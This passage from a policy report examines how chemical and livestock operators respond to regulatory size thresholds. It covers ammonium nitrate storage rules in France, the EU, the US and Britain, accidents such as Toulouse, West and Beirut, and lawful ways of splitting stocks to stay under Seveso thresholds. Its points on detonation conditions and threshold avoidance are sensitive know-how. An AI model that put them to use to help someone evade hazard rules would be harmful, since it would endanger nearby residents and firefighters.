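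The Massachusetts percentages can't be applied directly to the rest of the United States. Factories there reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, so more of them may have been near the threshold to begin with. The percentages are even harder to apply to Seveso, where the thresholds apply to the largest amount present at any one time. A factory could use 50,000 pounds of solvent in a year and never have more than 5,000 in its tanks.

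### Hog farms and the 2,500-head threshold

The livestock study comes closer to showing that a rule changed behaviour, because the duties became heavier while the threshold stayed the same. In 2003 EPA tightened its rules on how large livestock farms handle manure and spread it on land. The threshold for farms that fatten hogs for market was 2,500 animals both before and after the change.

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) summarises a comparison of the American agricultural censuses of 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly with farm size around 2,500 animals, but by 2007 there was a sharp break at that point. Sneeringer and Key estimate that 8% of the farms near the threshold that might have come under the rules had avoided them by staying just below it. In some states the figure was as high as 23%.

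Unlike the chemical registers, the farm census covers both sides of the threshold. It is a statistical survey rather than a report filed with the inspectors who enforce the manure rules, so farmers had less reason to understate their numbers than the French employers who reported 49 workers while their firms kept growing.

The main rival explanation is barn size. A standard modern hog barn holds 1,200 animals, so a farm with two barns has room for 2,400 and lands just below the threshold by accident. Comparing censuses helps account for this, because the threshold stayed the same and two-barn farms already existed in 2002. But 1,200-head barns were also becoming more common during those years, which alone would have added farms at 2,400. Sneeringer and Key therefore checked whether farms were also clustering at other multiples of 1,200, where the law makes no difference. They were, but the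 increase at 2,400 after the new rules was larger. Accounting for barn size reduced the estimate of avoidance but did not eliminate it.

Standard tank sizes create the same problem in chemical storage. If a manufacturer's standard ammonia tank holds slightly less than 10,000 pounds, a cluster of sites below the threshold may reflect the tank's size. The hog study suggests checking this by looking for clusters at multiples of the standard size that are far from any threshold.

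The manure rules reduced pollution even though some farms stayed small enough to avoid them. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) matched Iowa's livestock farm records with data from river monitors below the farms, and found that the 2003 rules cut ammonia concentrations downstream of large hog farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. Most farms near the threshold had not avoided the rules, and a farm far above it would have had to give up too many animals to get under it.

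In their journal article *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Sneeringer and Key also found that avoidance came mainly from new farms that started out just below the threshold. Existing farms had less to gain from shrinking because a barn costs almost as much half empty as full, while new farms could choose a barn's size before building it.

If chemical sites behave in the same way, the type of site should matter. An existing warehouse can get below a new threshold within weeks by cancelling its next delivery. A refrigeration system is more like a barn, because its vessels and pipes largely fix the amount of ammonia it needs, so it is cheapest to keep it under 10,000 pounds at the design stage. A cold store that opens with 9,500 pounds never enters EPA's register, so it would not appear in any count of sites that left.

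## Why is so much ammonium nitrate stored outside major-hazard rules?

High thresholds seem to be the main reason so much ammonium nitrate in France is outside major-hazard rules. A French merchant can keep 1,249 tonnes of high-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser without coming under the Seveso rules, provided the site holds no other listed substance. The shed that exploded at Toulouse in 2001 held about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate.

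There are two other reasons, and lowering a threshold would address neither. The United States left ammonium nitrate off the lists of chemicals covered by its accident-prevention programmes, so no quantity of it triggers them. European law exempts goods in temporary storage during transport, such as cargo on a quay waiting for a lorry.

### The French ladder

Pure ammonium nitrate contains 35% nitrogen by weight, and quarries use it, mixed with fuel oil, as a cheap explosive. Fertiliser makers add inert material such as calcium carbonate to make it less reactive, which also leaves less nitrogen in each tonne. The most common high-grade product in France contains 33.5% nitrogen, so it is about 95% ammonium nitrate. France uses about 1.5 million tonnes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser a year, according to *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d’ammonitrates dans les ports maritimes*, a report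 that two government inspectorates wrote after the 2020 Beirut port explosion.

The French duty to file a declaration begins well below the two Seveso tiers. *Stockage des engrais* (2022), a press release from the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara, gives the threshold as 250 tonnes for loose fertiliser and 500 tonnes for fertiliser in big bags. The lower threshold for loose fertiliser makes some sense, because a loose heap picks up dirt and fuel more easily than a bag, and contamination makes an explosion more likely.

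| Tonnes | Accident or legal threshold |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Amount in the farm store that exploded at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez in 2003 |
| 250 | French declaration, for loose high-grade fertiliser |
| About 300 | Amount in the shed that exploded at Toulouse in 2001 (rejected material) |
| 500 | French declaration, for high-grade fertiliser in big bags |
| 1,250 | Seveso lower tier |
| 5,000 | Seveso upper tier |

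The inspectorates found that French farmers often store tens of tonnes of ammonium nitrate and don't seem particularly aware of the risks. A farm with 60 tonnes in a barn is far below even the lowest legal threshold, yet it has at least twenty times as much as the store at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez.

The Toulouse explosion killed 31 people, injured more than 2,000 and caused damage up to 5 kilometres away. Grande Paroisse's factory also stored ammonia and chlorine and was already covered by Seveso, and the shed had a permit for 500 tonnes. *Ammonium Nitrate Safety*, Wood and Duffield's summary of a European workshop held four months after the accident, reports that the shed held "off-specification" material, meaning product that had failed to meet the maker's own standards. French officials told the workshop that most of the country's ammonium nitrate plants and stores had either overlooked the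 risks of such material or managed them very badly.

The EU responded in 2003 by giving off-specification material its own, much lower thresholds. These are now 10 tonnes for the lower tier and 50 for the upper, and they also apply to fertiliser that fails the required detonation-resistance test. The Toulouse shed held about six times the current upper-tier threshold. Sound fertiliser has higher thresholds, so although a merchant with 1,249 tonnes of it stores about four times the Toulouse tonnage, it would be misleading to say the hazard is four times as great.

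Sound fertiliser can deteriorate, though. Ammonium nitrate changes its crystal form at 32°C, and repeated warming and cooling around that temperature breaks the granules into finer, more reactive particles. The inspectorates report that at two French manufacturers, in 2008 and 2009, batches that had passed the detonation test could fail it three months later. If a merchant holds 1,000 tonnes and 60 of them would now fail, the site exceeds the upper-tier threshold for unsound material, but the merchant may still believe the site is 250 tonnes below the lower-tier threshold for sound fertiliser.

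### How much of a stock can explode?

Regulators tolerate large stocks partly because clean fertiliser is very hard to detonate. Flames, sparks and friction can't set it off. A detonation also dies out in a heap that is too narrow, and Wood and Duffield put the minimum width for dense ammonium nitrate at more than 7 metres. A cube 7 metres wide would weigh about 340 tonnes at the density they give. Fire is still dangerous because it can melt the fertiliser, which makes it easier to detonate, especially if it mixes with fuel or collects in a confined space.

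Past accidents also show that a large stock does not always produce a large explosion. In 1973 a severe fire in an American store set off a few tonnes but left the main heap of 14,000 tonnes unaffected. In 1978, 500 tonnes in a US warehouse did not explode when the warehouse caught fire. Early estimates of the blast at Toulouse implied that 40 to 80 tonnes had detonated, out of the 300 to 400 tonnes that Wood and Duffield report were in the shed. The tonnage limits how large the explosion can be, but how much of the stock detonates depends on its condition and on what is stored beside it.

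This weakens the case for a low threshold but doesn't remove it. At Saint-Romain-en-Jarez, 2 or 3 tonnes were enough for an explosion because the fertiliser was stored near combustible material in a building that caught fire. Some people interviewed by the inspectorates argued that the risk on farms must be minor, since no farm fire involving ammonium nitrate had killed anyone in France since 2003. Fire services replied that one of the first things they do at a farm fire is check for ammonium nitrate, so that they can prevent an explosion. The lack of deaths may partly reflect these precautions. But firefighters can only take them if someone knows what is in the barn, and a store below the declaration threshold need not appear in any official file.

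A site can stay below a threshold of hundreds of tonnes and still hold enough ammonium nitrate for a very large explosion. By the cube-root rule for blast damage, if the same share of each stock detonated, the damage radius for 249 tonnes would be only 6% smaller than for 300 tonnes. For 1,249 tonnes, it would be about 60% larger than for 300 tonnes.

The definition of high-grade fertiliser also uses a threshold, 28% nitrogen, which is equivalent to 80% ammonium nitrate. Regulators have long assumed that anything richer has significant explosive properties, but Wood and Duffield say that nobody could establish the precise basis for the figure. They add that the hazard falls with the ammonium nitrate content, though some danger remains below 28% nitrogen. A manufacturer that adds enough limestone to lower the nitrogen content to 27% moves its product into a less regulated class, and in this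 case the product probably does become safer.

### The fertiliser at Strasbourg

On 6 June 2018 a dust explosion wrecked a grain silo beside the Rhine in Strasbourg and seriously injured three people. The site belonged to a farm cooperative, Comptoir agricole, according to Reuters' *Blast at grain silo in eastern France leaves several injured* (2018). Big bags of fertiliser, recently unloaded from a barge, stood near the silo. BARPI's *Grave explosion dans un silo de cellules verticales ouvertes* (2019), the French environment ministry's account of the accident, records that the bags were removed the same day to prevent a second accident.

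Firefighters reportedly found about 480 tonnes of bagged fertiliser at the cooperative. If that figure is right and the fertiliser was high-grade, the stock was about 20 tonnes below the declaration threshold for big bags. It was also larger than the stock in the Toulouse shed, and it stood close to a building full of combustible dust.

The 480 tonnes reported at Strasbourg is consistent with deliberately staying below the 500-tonne threshold, but it is weak evidence of intent. An operator who never thought about the threshold might have held the same amount because of the size of the barge's cargo, the floor space available or what the cooperative's members had ordered. No statement of intent has come to light for Strasbourg, unlike for the warehouse operator that capped its aerosols at 495 tonnes.

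The tonnage on a single day doesn't even show whether the law applies. In 2023 inspectors visited the Interval cooperative at Saint-Loup, in eastern France. The site had permission for 2,400 tonnes of loose high-grade fertiliser and held 750 tonnes that day, according to the government's public hazard database (Géorisques, 2023). Seveso counts a site's maximum likely stock, so this one is in the lower tier, though someone who saw only the 750 tonnes might have thought it was staying below the 1,250-tonne threshold. Similarly, a cooperative with 480 tonnes in June could have held more in February, before the spring spreading, and been over the threshold all along.

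There is clearer evidence of avoidance in this trade, but it concerns packaging. European fertiliser rules require sellers to deliver high-grade ammonium nitrate to the final user in bags if it carries the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU standards. *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d’ammonitrates dans les ports maritimes* notes that sellers in France generally leave the mark off so that they can sell the fertiliser loose. This is lawful because France also accepts fertiliser made to its own national standard, and it doesn't require anyone to store less. The practice suggests that at least some in the industry will change how they operate to avoid a safety rule when an easy alternative exists.

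### The 150-tonne proposal

The inspectorates thought French law made too little distinction between high-grade fertiliser and the medium grades, which contain 24.5% to 28% nitrogen. They wanted heavier obligations for high-grade fertiliser and lighter ones for medium-grade, to give buyers a reason to switch, but didn't propose banning high-grade fertiliser on safety grounds. Their recommendations included lowering the threshold at which stores of loose high-grade fertiliser need a full permit. They also suggested that the government might lower the declaration thresholds once it had the results of a national inspection campaign planned for 2021.

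In January 2022 the environment ministry opened a consultation on a single declaration threshold of 150 tonnes for high-grade fertiliser, loose or bagged. This would have cut the limit by 40% for loose fertiliser and by 70% for big bags. By the cube-root rule, the blast radius of the largest undeclared store would shrink by about 16% for loose fertiliser and by a third for big bags. A bigger gain might come from the stores that stayed above 150 tonnes, since they would have to follow storage rules and the authorities would know where they were.

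The proposal concerned only the least strict tier of French regulation, so any store holding between 150 and 1,249 tonnes would still have been outside Seveso.

Yara called the plan a disaster for French production. It predicted that farmers would switch to urea and nitrogen solutions, which are mostly imported and which it said were worse for air quality and the climate. The company expected to lose sales equal to the entire output of its Montoir-de-Bretagne plant, or 40% of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser it makes in France.

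Yara had an interest in the outcome, and its release gives no calculation for the 40%. A rough check suggests that the new threshold would have directly affected few farms. At 33.5% nitrogen, 150 tonnes of fertiliser contains about 50 tonnes of nitrogen. Assuming an ordinary rate of 170 kilograms per hectare of wheat, that is enough for nearly 300 hectares, roughly four times the size of the average French farm. The threshold would mostly have applied to large arable farms and distributors. But if Yara's estimate is right, a large part of its production must pass through bagged stores of between 150 and 500 tonnes, none of which has to file a declaration. This would support the ministry's concern as well as Yara's.

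Farm groups objected too. *Ammonitrates sans surveillance* (2022), an article by the Breton investigative outlet Splann !, reports a complaint from the FNSEA, the country's main farmers' union, that the ministry had not studied the economic effects. On 15 March 2022 the government's advisory council on industrial risks, the CSPRT, backed both the decree and the accompanying order. Its *Rapport annuel 2022* records several votes against and many abstentions. The council approved most other texts that year with no votes against.

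A Senate committee then declined to take a position on storage thresholds until the inspectorates had reported on the cost, according to the Sénat's *Risques liés au nitrate d'ammonium dans les ports* (2022). The committee expected that report by the end of the year. In late July, Splann ! wrote that the ministry's texts had still not been adopted.

In July 2023, the inspectorates published their second report, *Suites à donner au rapport CGE/CGEDD de 2020*. In it, Pascal, Pillet and André (2023) forecast that operators would adapt to a lower threshold instead of bringing their stores up to standard. That fits the incentive to stay just below a threshold, since a distributor with 180 tonnes could probably cut its stock to 149 tonnes more cheaply than it could refit a building.

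Whether adaptation would make people safer depends on the form it takes. A distributor could:

- hold less and take deliveries more often, which puts less fertiliser in one place but more lorries on the road;
- split the stock between several sheds, which limits the largest explosion but gives fire more places to start;
- switch to urea, which removes the ammonium nitrate but brings the problems that Yara describes;
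- switch to medium-grade fertiliser, which lowers the explosion risk but takes up more space.

The last option, switching to a medium-grade fertiliser, would suit the inspectorates best. A common medium-grade product has 27% nitrogen, so it would take about 310 tonnes to supply as much nitrogen as 250 tonnes of the usual high-grade fertiliser. International transport rules don't class this product as dangerous, although specialists disagree about how much safer it is. Merchants in France gain little by switching because storage law there still treats the two grades almost alike, as Pascal and colleagues complain.

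A later report went further than the first, concluding that France could and should stop selling high-grade fertiliser loose. It set out two scenarios for the high-grade fertiliser still on sale: lower the declaration threshold, or abolish the product and help manufacturers and distributors with the transition. Ireland and Australia had already restricted high-grade fertiliser heavily, mainly because bombers can use it. The report also found that the number of declared stores was poorly known and that inspections showed widespread breaches. A lower threshold would add stores to a register that the government already had trouble keeping.

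A lower declaration threshold was therefore still only an option in mid-2023. There is no clear sign that the government has adopted one since, and the 250- and 500-tonne thresholds appear to remain in place in 2026. This conclusion is tentative because a technical change to the French list could attract little attention.

### A substance missing from the list

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser dealer in West, a small town in Texas, set off about 27 tonnes (30 US tons) of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders.

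The dealer could store any amount of ammonium nitrate without coming under either of the main accident-prevention programmes, because the chemical was on neither EPA's list for the Risk Management Program nor OSHA's list for Process Safety Management. The dealer had filed a plan with EPA for its tanks of anhydrous ammonia. That plan had to consider how ammonia might escape, but not what a fire might do to the ammonium nitrate in the same yard. OSHA had a separate standard for storing ammonium nitrate, but neither programme required the dealer to analyse the chemical's hazards or plan for an explosion.

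Avoidance can't explain a gap of this kind, because the dealer would have been in the same legal position with 3 tonnes or 3,000. A researcher looking for bunching among American fertiliser stores would have no threshold to check, at least under these two programmes.

Adding ammonium nitrate to the US lists would have covered the store at West only if the threshold had been low enough. The store held about 27 tonnes, roughly six times the 10,000-pound threshold that applies to ammonia. Europe's list does include ammonium nitrate, but 27 tonnes of sound fertiliser is about 2% of the quantity for Seveso's lower tier. It is also far below both French declaration thresholds, and below the 150-tonne threshold that Yara fought. A store like the one at West could therefore fall outside major-hazard law in the United States because ammonium nitrate was not listed, and in Europe because the quantity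 was too small.

The Toulouse shed shows that even a listed substance can get too little attention. When France asked the 2002 workshop to consider whether European law covered ammonium nitrate adequately, rejected material had no category of its own. It belonged to the same chemical family as the fertiliser in the next building, and many operators had not assessed it separately. The EU added a category for it, because a lower threshold for good fertiliser would not have addressed the problem.

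### Fertiliser in transit

Outside the sites it already covers, the Seveso Directive excludes the transport of dangerous substances, the temporary storage directly connected with it, and loading and unloading at docks. A merchant who keeps 2,000 tonnes of high-grade fertiliser in a warehouse has all the lower-tier duties, but the same amount may trigger none of them while it is on a quay being transferred from a ship to lorries.

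The exclusion is reasonable where transport law provides the same protection. About 130,000 tonnes of high-grade fertiliser enter France through its seaports each year. Unloading it loose there has been illegal since a ship carrying ammonium nitrate exploded at Brest in 1947. National rules for seaports also limit the size of each stack, set minimum distances between stacks and require guards for larger ones. The government tightened these rules in February 2022.

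River ports handle less, about 50,000 tonnes a year, under much looser rules. The Sénat found that French law had few provisions on handling dangerous goods on riverbanks. International rules require prefects, the state's local representatives, to approve the places where boats load and unload such goods, but France had not written that duty into its own law. According to *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d'ammonitrates dans les ports maritimes*, neither the river ports nor the national waterways authority knew how much dangerous cargo passed through. The senators wanted river rules brought into line with those for the sea by January 2024. They also warned against undue alarm, because the traffic was small and the operators they visited had behaved responsibly.

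Temporary storage can last much longer than planned. The 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that exploded in Beirut in August 2020 arrived as cargo on a ship that never completed its voyage. Workers unloaded it in 2014, and it stayed in a port warehouse for almost six years, later beside tyres and fireworks. Several authorities understood the danger but disagreed about who was responsible. The inspectorates count 204 people killed in the explosion. The material was nearly pure ammonium nitrate for making explosives, for which the Seveso thresholds are 350 tonnes for the lower tier and 2,500 tonnes for the upper tier. European law didn't apply in Lebanon, but a stock of that size in an EU warehouse would belong in the upper tier, unless its owner could still describe it as in transit.

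The same question arises on a smaller scale at Strasbourg. The fertiliser near the silo had just come off a barge. If lorries were due to take it to other depots, the transport exclusion might have applied whatever the tonnage, and the 20-tonne gap between the reported stock and the declaration threshold might not have affected what the cooperative did.

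## What stops a chemical operator from splitting a stock?

The Seveso rules make it pointless to split a stock within a single site, because everything the operator holds there counts toward the threshold. They do much less to prevent splitting a stock between sites or companies.

Suppose a French merchant wants to hold 1,500 tonnes of sound high-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser and no other listed substance. That is 250 tonnes over the lower-tier threshold. The merchant could divide the stock in four ways.

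| Arrangement | What Seveso adds together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one site, 750 tonnes in each | Both buildings | One site with 1,500 tonnes, in the lower tier |
| Two distant sites, 750 tonnes at each | Nothing | Two sites outside Seveso |
| Two independent companies on adjoining land, 750 tonnes each | Nothing | Two sites outside Seveso |
| 1,200 tonnes on the merchant's site and 300 in a neighbour's warehouse | The 300 tonnes and the neighbour's own stock | The merchant is outside Seveso, and so is the neighbour unless its total reaches 1,250 tonnes |

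All four are lawful ways to store fertiliser, but only the last three keep the merchant outside Seveso. The merchant doesn't need a business reason to choose one of those three, because the Directive has no general rule against arranging a stock to avoid its duties.

### What counts as one site

The European Union defines an establishment as "the whole location under the control of an operator where dangerous substances are present". An operator is "any natural or legal person who operates or controls an establishment or installation". The authorities therefore need to know where the location ends and who controls it, but not whether an accident in one building could spread to another.

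The merchant with two buildings on one site has 1,500 tonnes in one location, even if the buildings are a kilometre apart with a thick wall between them. Storing some of the fertiliser in wagons on the site's own railway siding wouldn't lower that total, because the definition of an installation includes private sidings and unloading quays that serve it.

As a small exception, an operator can ignore up to 2% of the qualifying quantity if it is kept where it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For this fertiliser that is 25 tonnes, which would still leave the merchant with 1,475 tonnes.

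The merchant also cannot avoid Seveso by replacing some of the fertiliser with a different dangerous product. When no single substance reaches its threshold, an EU rule adds up the amounts of substances with similar hazards, each as a fraction of its own threshold. A site with 1,000 tonnes of fertiliser (80% of the threshold) and 15 tonnes of an oxidiser with a 50-tonne threshold (30%) has a total of 110%, so Seveso applies.

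Dividing a stock within a site can still affect emergency planning. After the Toulouse explosion, the Ministère de l'Aménagement du Territoire et de l'Environnement's *Circulaire du 21/01/02 relative aux Installations classées* (2002) set out how prefects should estimate the largest plausible blast at big fertiliser stores. For a well-built store, they were to assume that 10% of the fertiliser in the largest storage bay would detonate. If a store had two separate bays of 750 tonnes each, that meant 75 tonnes, half the figure for a single heap of 1,500 tonnes. If the bays adjoined and the walls between them were substandard, prefects had to consider several bays exploding together, with more than 10% of the fertiliser reacting. Good separation reduced the size of the blast the authorities planned for, but it didn't change the site's tier.

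The second arrangement works because the definition refers to one location and the Directive sets no limit on a company's total stock. A cooperative with fifty depots of 1,000 tonnes each would have 50,000 tonnes of fertiliser and no Seveso site. It might have chosen fifty depots to be near its members' farms, so the pattern alone would be poor evidence of avoidance.

A merchant who already runs a lower-tier Seveso site can't split its stock unnoticed, because operators of Seveso sites must inform the authority before significantly increasing or decreasing the quantity they have notified. A new business that starts with 750 tonnes in each of two towns has no such duty, because neither site has ever been under Seveso.

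### Companies on adjoining land

In the third arrangement, the two sheds may stand 20 metres apart on either side of a fence. A fire in one could set off the fertiliser in the other. The sheds still count separately under Seveso if the companies are independent, because each company controls only its own location.

A second shed run by the merchant's own subsidiary would be harder to classify. If the merchant's staff filled both sheds and decided how much went into each, an inspector could argue that the merchant "operates or controls" the whole location, whoever holds the lease. Countries can also choose to treat anyone given "decisive economic or decision-making power over the technical functioning" of a site as its operator. The argument would be weaker if the subsidiary had its own manager and staff. The definitions do not mention companies in the same group, so the classification may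 depend on the facts and on national law.

The Directive's duties about neighbouring sites apply only once a site is in one of the tiers. A Seveso operator describing its surroundings to the authority must include any available details of neighbouring sites not covered by Seveso that could add to the danger.

The authority must then identify groups of Seveso sites that are close enough to increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. Regulators call this a domino effect. Operators in such a group must exchange information and account for the combined hazard in their prevention policies and in any safety reports and emergency plans they have. They must also help inform the public and neighbouring sites that Seveso doesn't cover.

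These duties don't apply between the two 750-tonne sheds, because neither company has to notify and the authority has no Seveso sites to group together. If a Seveso fuel depot stood across the road, its operator would have to include any available details of the sheds in its notification and help inform the two companies about the danger from the depot. The companies would still have no duties under the Directive.

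In the fourth arrangement, the merchant keeps 1,200 tonnes and pays a neighbour to store 300. The 300 tonnes count toward the neighbour's total because the neighbour controls the warehouse, regardless of who owns the fertiliser. If the neighbour already has 1,000 tonnes of the same product, its site now holds 1,300 tonnes and enters the lower tier, while the merchant stays below it. If the merchant instead rents the building, keeps the keys and runs it with its own staff, the 300 tonnes are probably under the merchant's control. The two buildings would then form one location with 1,500 tonnes.

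### The Rouen fire and French warehouses

On 26 September 2019, a fire in Rouen burned about 9,500 tonnes of products on two neighbouring sites, a Lubrizol factory that made lubricant additives and a group of warehouses run by Normandie Logistique. The factory was in Seveso's upper tier. Seveso did not cover the warehouses, although some of the goods in them belonged to Lubrizol.

Lubrizol's use of the warehouses isn't evidence of avoidance, because the factory was in the upper tier anyway. But the fire shows the danger of the third and fourth arrangements, where a single accident can involve two stocks that the law counts separately.

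The government responded with a plan that changed how France classifies warehouses. French law has three levels of control below and alongside Seveso: declaration, registration and a full permit. The French list had one entry for covered warehouses and others for stores of paper, wood, plastics and refrigerated goods, so an operator could classify parts of a warehouse under different entries. If registration began at 50,000 cubic metres under each entry, a warehouse of 80,000 cubic metres would need to register, but two parts of 40,000 classified separately might only need declarations.

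France now classifies a warehouse as a whole and limits the use of these overlapping entries. According to the Direction générale de la prévention des risques' *Guide de l'application de l'arrêté ministériel du 11 avril 2017* (2023), the change was meant to stop operators from dividing warehouses to qualify for a less demanding regime. The guide describes such division as "possible", which shows that officials were worried about it but not that it was common.

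The same revision also relaxed the rules for some large warehouses by raising the size at which a warehouse needs a full permit. This change followed a report on making French logistics more competitive, which dated from July 2019, before the fire. In September 2020 the government tightened the fire-safety rules for new and existing warehouses.

The reform wouldn't affect the fertiliser merchant, because it concerns combustible goods stored under a roof, and high-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser has a separate entry on the French list. The reform's stated aim was also to stop operators from dividing a warehouse, not to add together the stocks of two neighbouring companies.

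### The American test

In the United States, OSHA and the EPA count separate tanks together if one accident could release the chemical from all of them. An operator who splits 16,000 pounds of ammonia between two tanks of 8,000 is therefore still over the 10,000-pound threshold if one accident could involve both. The test doesn't apply to ammonium nitrate, which is on neither agency's list.

EPA does not add together drums kept in different parts of a site if a release in one storage area could not affect the others. The owner or operator makes this judgement, which needs "a sound technical and scientific basis", and should be able to document it.

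OSHA reached the same position while writing its standard. Its 1990 proposal left companies unsure whether they had to add up all of a chemical in a plant. OSHA (2007) recounts telling them they did not, because its concern was how much could escape at one time. If a plant has more than 1,000 pounds of a chemical but uses it in small amounts in many places, the whole amount is unlikely to be released at once. Under the final standard, issued in 1992, companies therefore count the chemical in each process separately.

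OSHA's current enforcement directive, which *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Keith, 2024) adopted for Alaska, still accepts dispersal. An employer with more than the threshold quantity of a chemical is exempt from Process Safety Management (PSM) if it divides the chemical into smaller lots that are neither connected nor close enough for a release from one to involve another. An employer may also limit a quantity "to avoid being PSM covered", but it must be able to show that the process always contains less than the threshold quantity.

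The ammonia operator could avoid both federal programmes by putting the tanks at opposite ends of a large site. Under Seveso, both tanks would count toward the site's total, however far apart they were.

Much of the guidance from OSHA and EPA is about when two vessels count as separate. EPA's *General Applicability* tells operators to assume that automatic shut-off valves will fail. It also treats two tanks as one process even if a hose connects them only some of the time, because a tank could rupture while the hose is attached. OSHA applies similar rules.

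| Between the two vessels | Does it keep them separate? |
|---|---|
| A shut-off valve, or a valve that closes when the flow is too fast | No |
| A hose that workers attach only occasionally | No |
| An underground pipe | No |
| Sprinklers or self-closing fire doors | No |
| A fire wall or blast-resistant wall | It can, if the vessels aren't connected |
| A dike, which is a low wall that contains spills | Sometimes, depending on the substance |
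| Distance | Often outdoors, but rarely inside one open warehouse |

The first four don't count because they can fail or because they leave the vessels connected. OSHA accepts walls, dikes and distance for unconnected vessels because they work without anyone acting or any equipment operating.

Whether OSHA counts two tanks together also depends on what they hold. In an example from OSHA's directive, two propane tanks hold 8,000 pounds each and share a dike wall. A leak from one could form a cloud that ignites and damages the other, so OSHA counts them as one process with 16,000 pounds. If the same tanks held ammonia, OSHA would count them separately, because a spill from one would not reasonably be expected to cause a release from the other.

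EPA's guidance might lead to a different answer for the ammonia tanks. It tells operators to assume that a fire or explosion could start elsewhere, and to count vessels of toxic substances together if that event could release the contents of both. A fuel fire beside the shared dike wall might do that. But EPA also says it intends to interpret "process" as OSHA does, so it isn't clear which answer an operator could rely on.

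Neither agency sets a minimum distance between vessels. According to EPA's *Process identification and distance between vessels*, two vessels at opposite ends of a large warehouse might count as one process if a fire could engulf the whole building. The same distance outdoors might be enough to separate them. Operators may not assume that firefighters will stop a fire from spreading. EPA wants them to consider what would happen if the fire brigade arrived late, the water supply failed or the fire department decided to let the fire burn out.

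In one OSHA case, a plant used hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic gas, to treat plastic bottles. It stored the gas in two racks on opposite sides of a warehouse, at least 120 feet apart. Each rack held 960 pounds in twelve cylinders, just below the 1,000-pound threshold. A warehouse fire could burst the cylinders in both racks, so OSHA counted them together, for a total of 1,920 pounds. The company may have chosen 960 pounds because of the threshold, or the racks may have been made for a dozen cylinders. OSHA's test depends on where the cylinders are, so the agency didn't need to know the company's reason.

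Two distant tanks can count as one process because of the chemicals stored between them. In an EPA example, two vessels far apart each hold slightly less than the threshold quantity of the same substance. If the vessels between them hold other listed substances above the thresholds for those substances, all the vessels may form a single process. An operator trying to split a stock at a crowded chemical plant would therefore have to consider everything between the two tanks.

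### American rules on companies and vehicles

American law is clearer than Seveso about companies in the same group. In 2006, a review commission threw out citations against Motiva Enterprises because OSHA had never explained the phrase "on site in one location" in its standard. The next year, OSHA said the standard covers adjoining or nearby areas under the control of one employer "or group of affiliated employers". If a similar American merchant put one of two neighboring propane tanks in a subsidiary's name, OSHA could still count both together.

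EPA similarly looks at corporate control. Two divisions of one corporation on the same site can count as one source even if they have different managers. A public road or railway between two plots doesn't separate them, but two distant plants joined only by a pipeline are separate. To count as one source, the operations must also belong to the same industrial group, unless they primarily support the main business.

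Like Seveso, these rules usually don't add together the stocks of two independent companies. If each company kept 8,000 pounds of propane beside a shared fence, one fire could release 16,000 pounds, but neither company would have a process above the threshold. Within a single site, American law adds together less than Seveso does.

A railway tank car counts toward the threshold once the railway has left it on the company's private track and uncoupled the locomotive, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by keeping half its stock in parked tank cars. Lorries do create another gap, because OSHA treats a lorry's load as still in transit while it feeds a process with the tractor attached and the driver present. The lorry may carry more than the threshold quantity without bringing the process under OSHA's standard, as long as the process equipment itself always holds less than that.

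### Duties and powers below the threshold

Because splitting is often lawful, the backstops matter more. One is the general duty clause of the US Clean Air Act, which has no quantity threshold. It requires anyone who handles a listed substance, or any other extremely hazardous one, to identify how an accident could release it, keep the facility safe and limit the harm from any release. The clause applies to an 8,000-pound ammonia tank and may apply to some stores of ammonium nitrate, although EPA hasn't listed that chemical. But it doesn't require operators to file a plan, so EPA may not know about a tank until an inspector visits or an accident happens.

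French prefects can act against individual sites. In a 2002 circular, the Ministère de l'Aménagement du Territoire et de l'Environnement told them that they could use Article L. 514-4 of the environmental code against a fertiliser store below every threshold if it posed a serious danger, especially in a built-up area, but that this should remain exceptional. The ministry repealed the circular in June 2023, but the repeal didn't by itself remove the power, which comes from the code. A prefect still has to know that a store exists before using the power against it.

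In France, the declaration thresholds provide some of that information. If the merchant splits the stock between two sites of 750 tonnes each, the merchant still has to file a declaration for both, whether the fertiliser is loose or in big bags. The merchant would escape the Seveso duties, but the authorities would still be told about both sites.

Britain requires notification at much smaller quantities. According to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for farms, *What do I need to do?*, anyone with 25 tonnes or more of dangerous substances must notify the local fire service and the safety regulator, and put a warning sign at the entrance. High-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser counts toward the 25 tonnes because it is an oxidiser. Anyone with 150 tonnes or more of weaker ammonium nitrate fertilisers that are not classed as dangerous must notify only the fire service.

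The store that exploded in West, Texas, held about 27 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, just enough that under British rules its owner would have had to notify the authorities. Notification alone wouldn't have made the building safer, but the firefighters could have known what was inside.

British inspectors have also visited ammonium nitrate stores below the Seveso thresholds. HSE's *Delivery Guide (DG) for the Inspection of Ammonium Nitrate (AN) Strategic Topics*, which set priorities for 2012–13, allowed at most three years between inspections of lower-tier sites, five years for smaller stores that needed planning consent for hazardous substances, and eight years for stores too small to need consent. The guide did not cover farms. Inspectors had recently found ammonium nitrate in the same buildings as wood pulp and grain, and had seen patterns of non-compliance at larger and smaller companies.

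Low notification thresholds make it much harder to hide a stock by splitting it. The table shows how many sites the merchant would need to keep all 1,500 tonnes below each threshold.

| Threshold | Quantity | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso lower tier | 1,250 tonnes | 2 |
| French declaration, big bags | 500 tonnes | 4 |
| French declaration, loose fertiliser | 250 tonnes | 7 |
| British notification | 25 tonnes | 61 |

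If each extra warehouse costs €15,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the merchant would pay €15,000 a year to avoid Seveso's lower tier. Avoiding British notification as well would cost €900,000 a year, far more than sending a form to the regulator and the fire service.

Australia reportedly requires operators to notify the regulator once they hold more than 10% of the quantity that makes a site a major hazard facility, although details may vary between states. If the EU applied the same percentage to its lower-tier threshold for this fertiliser, operators would have to notify the regulator above 125 tonnes, and the merchant would need twelve sites to avoid doing so.

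## Do AI developers have reason to stop short, and have any done so?

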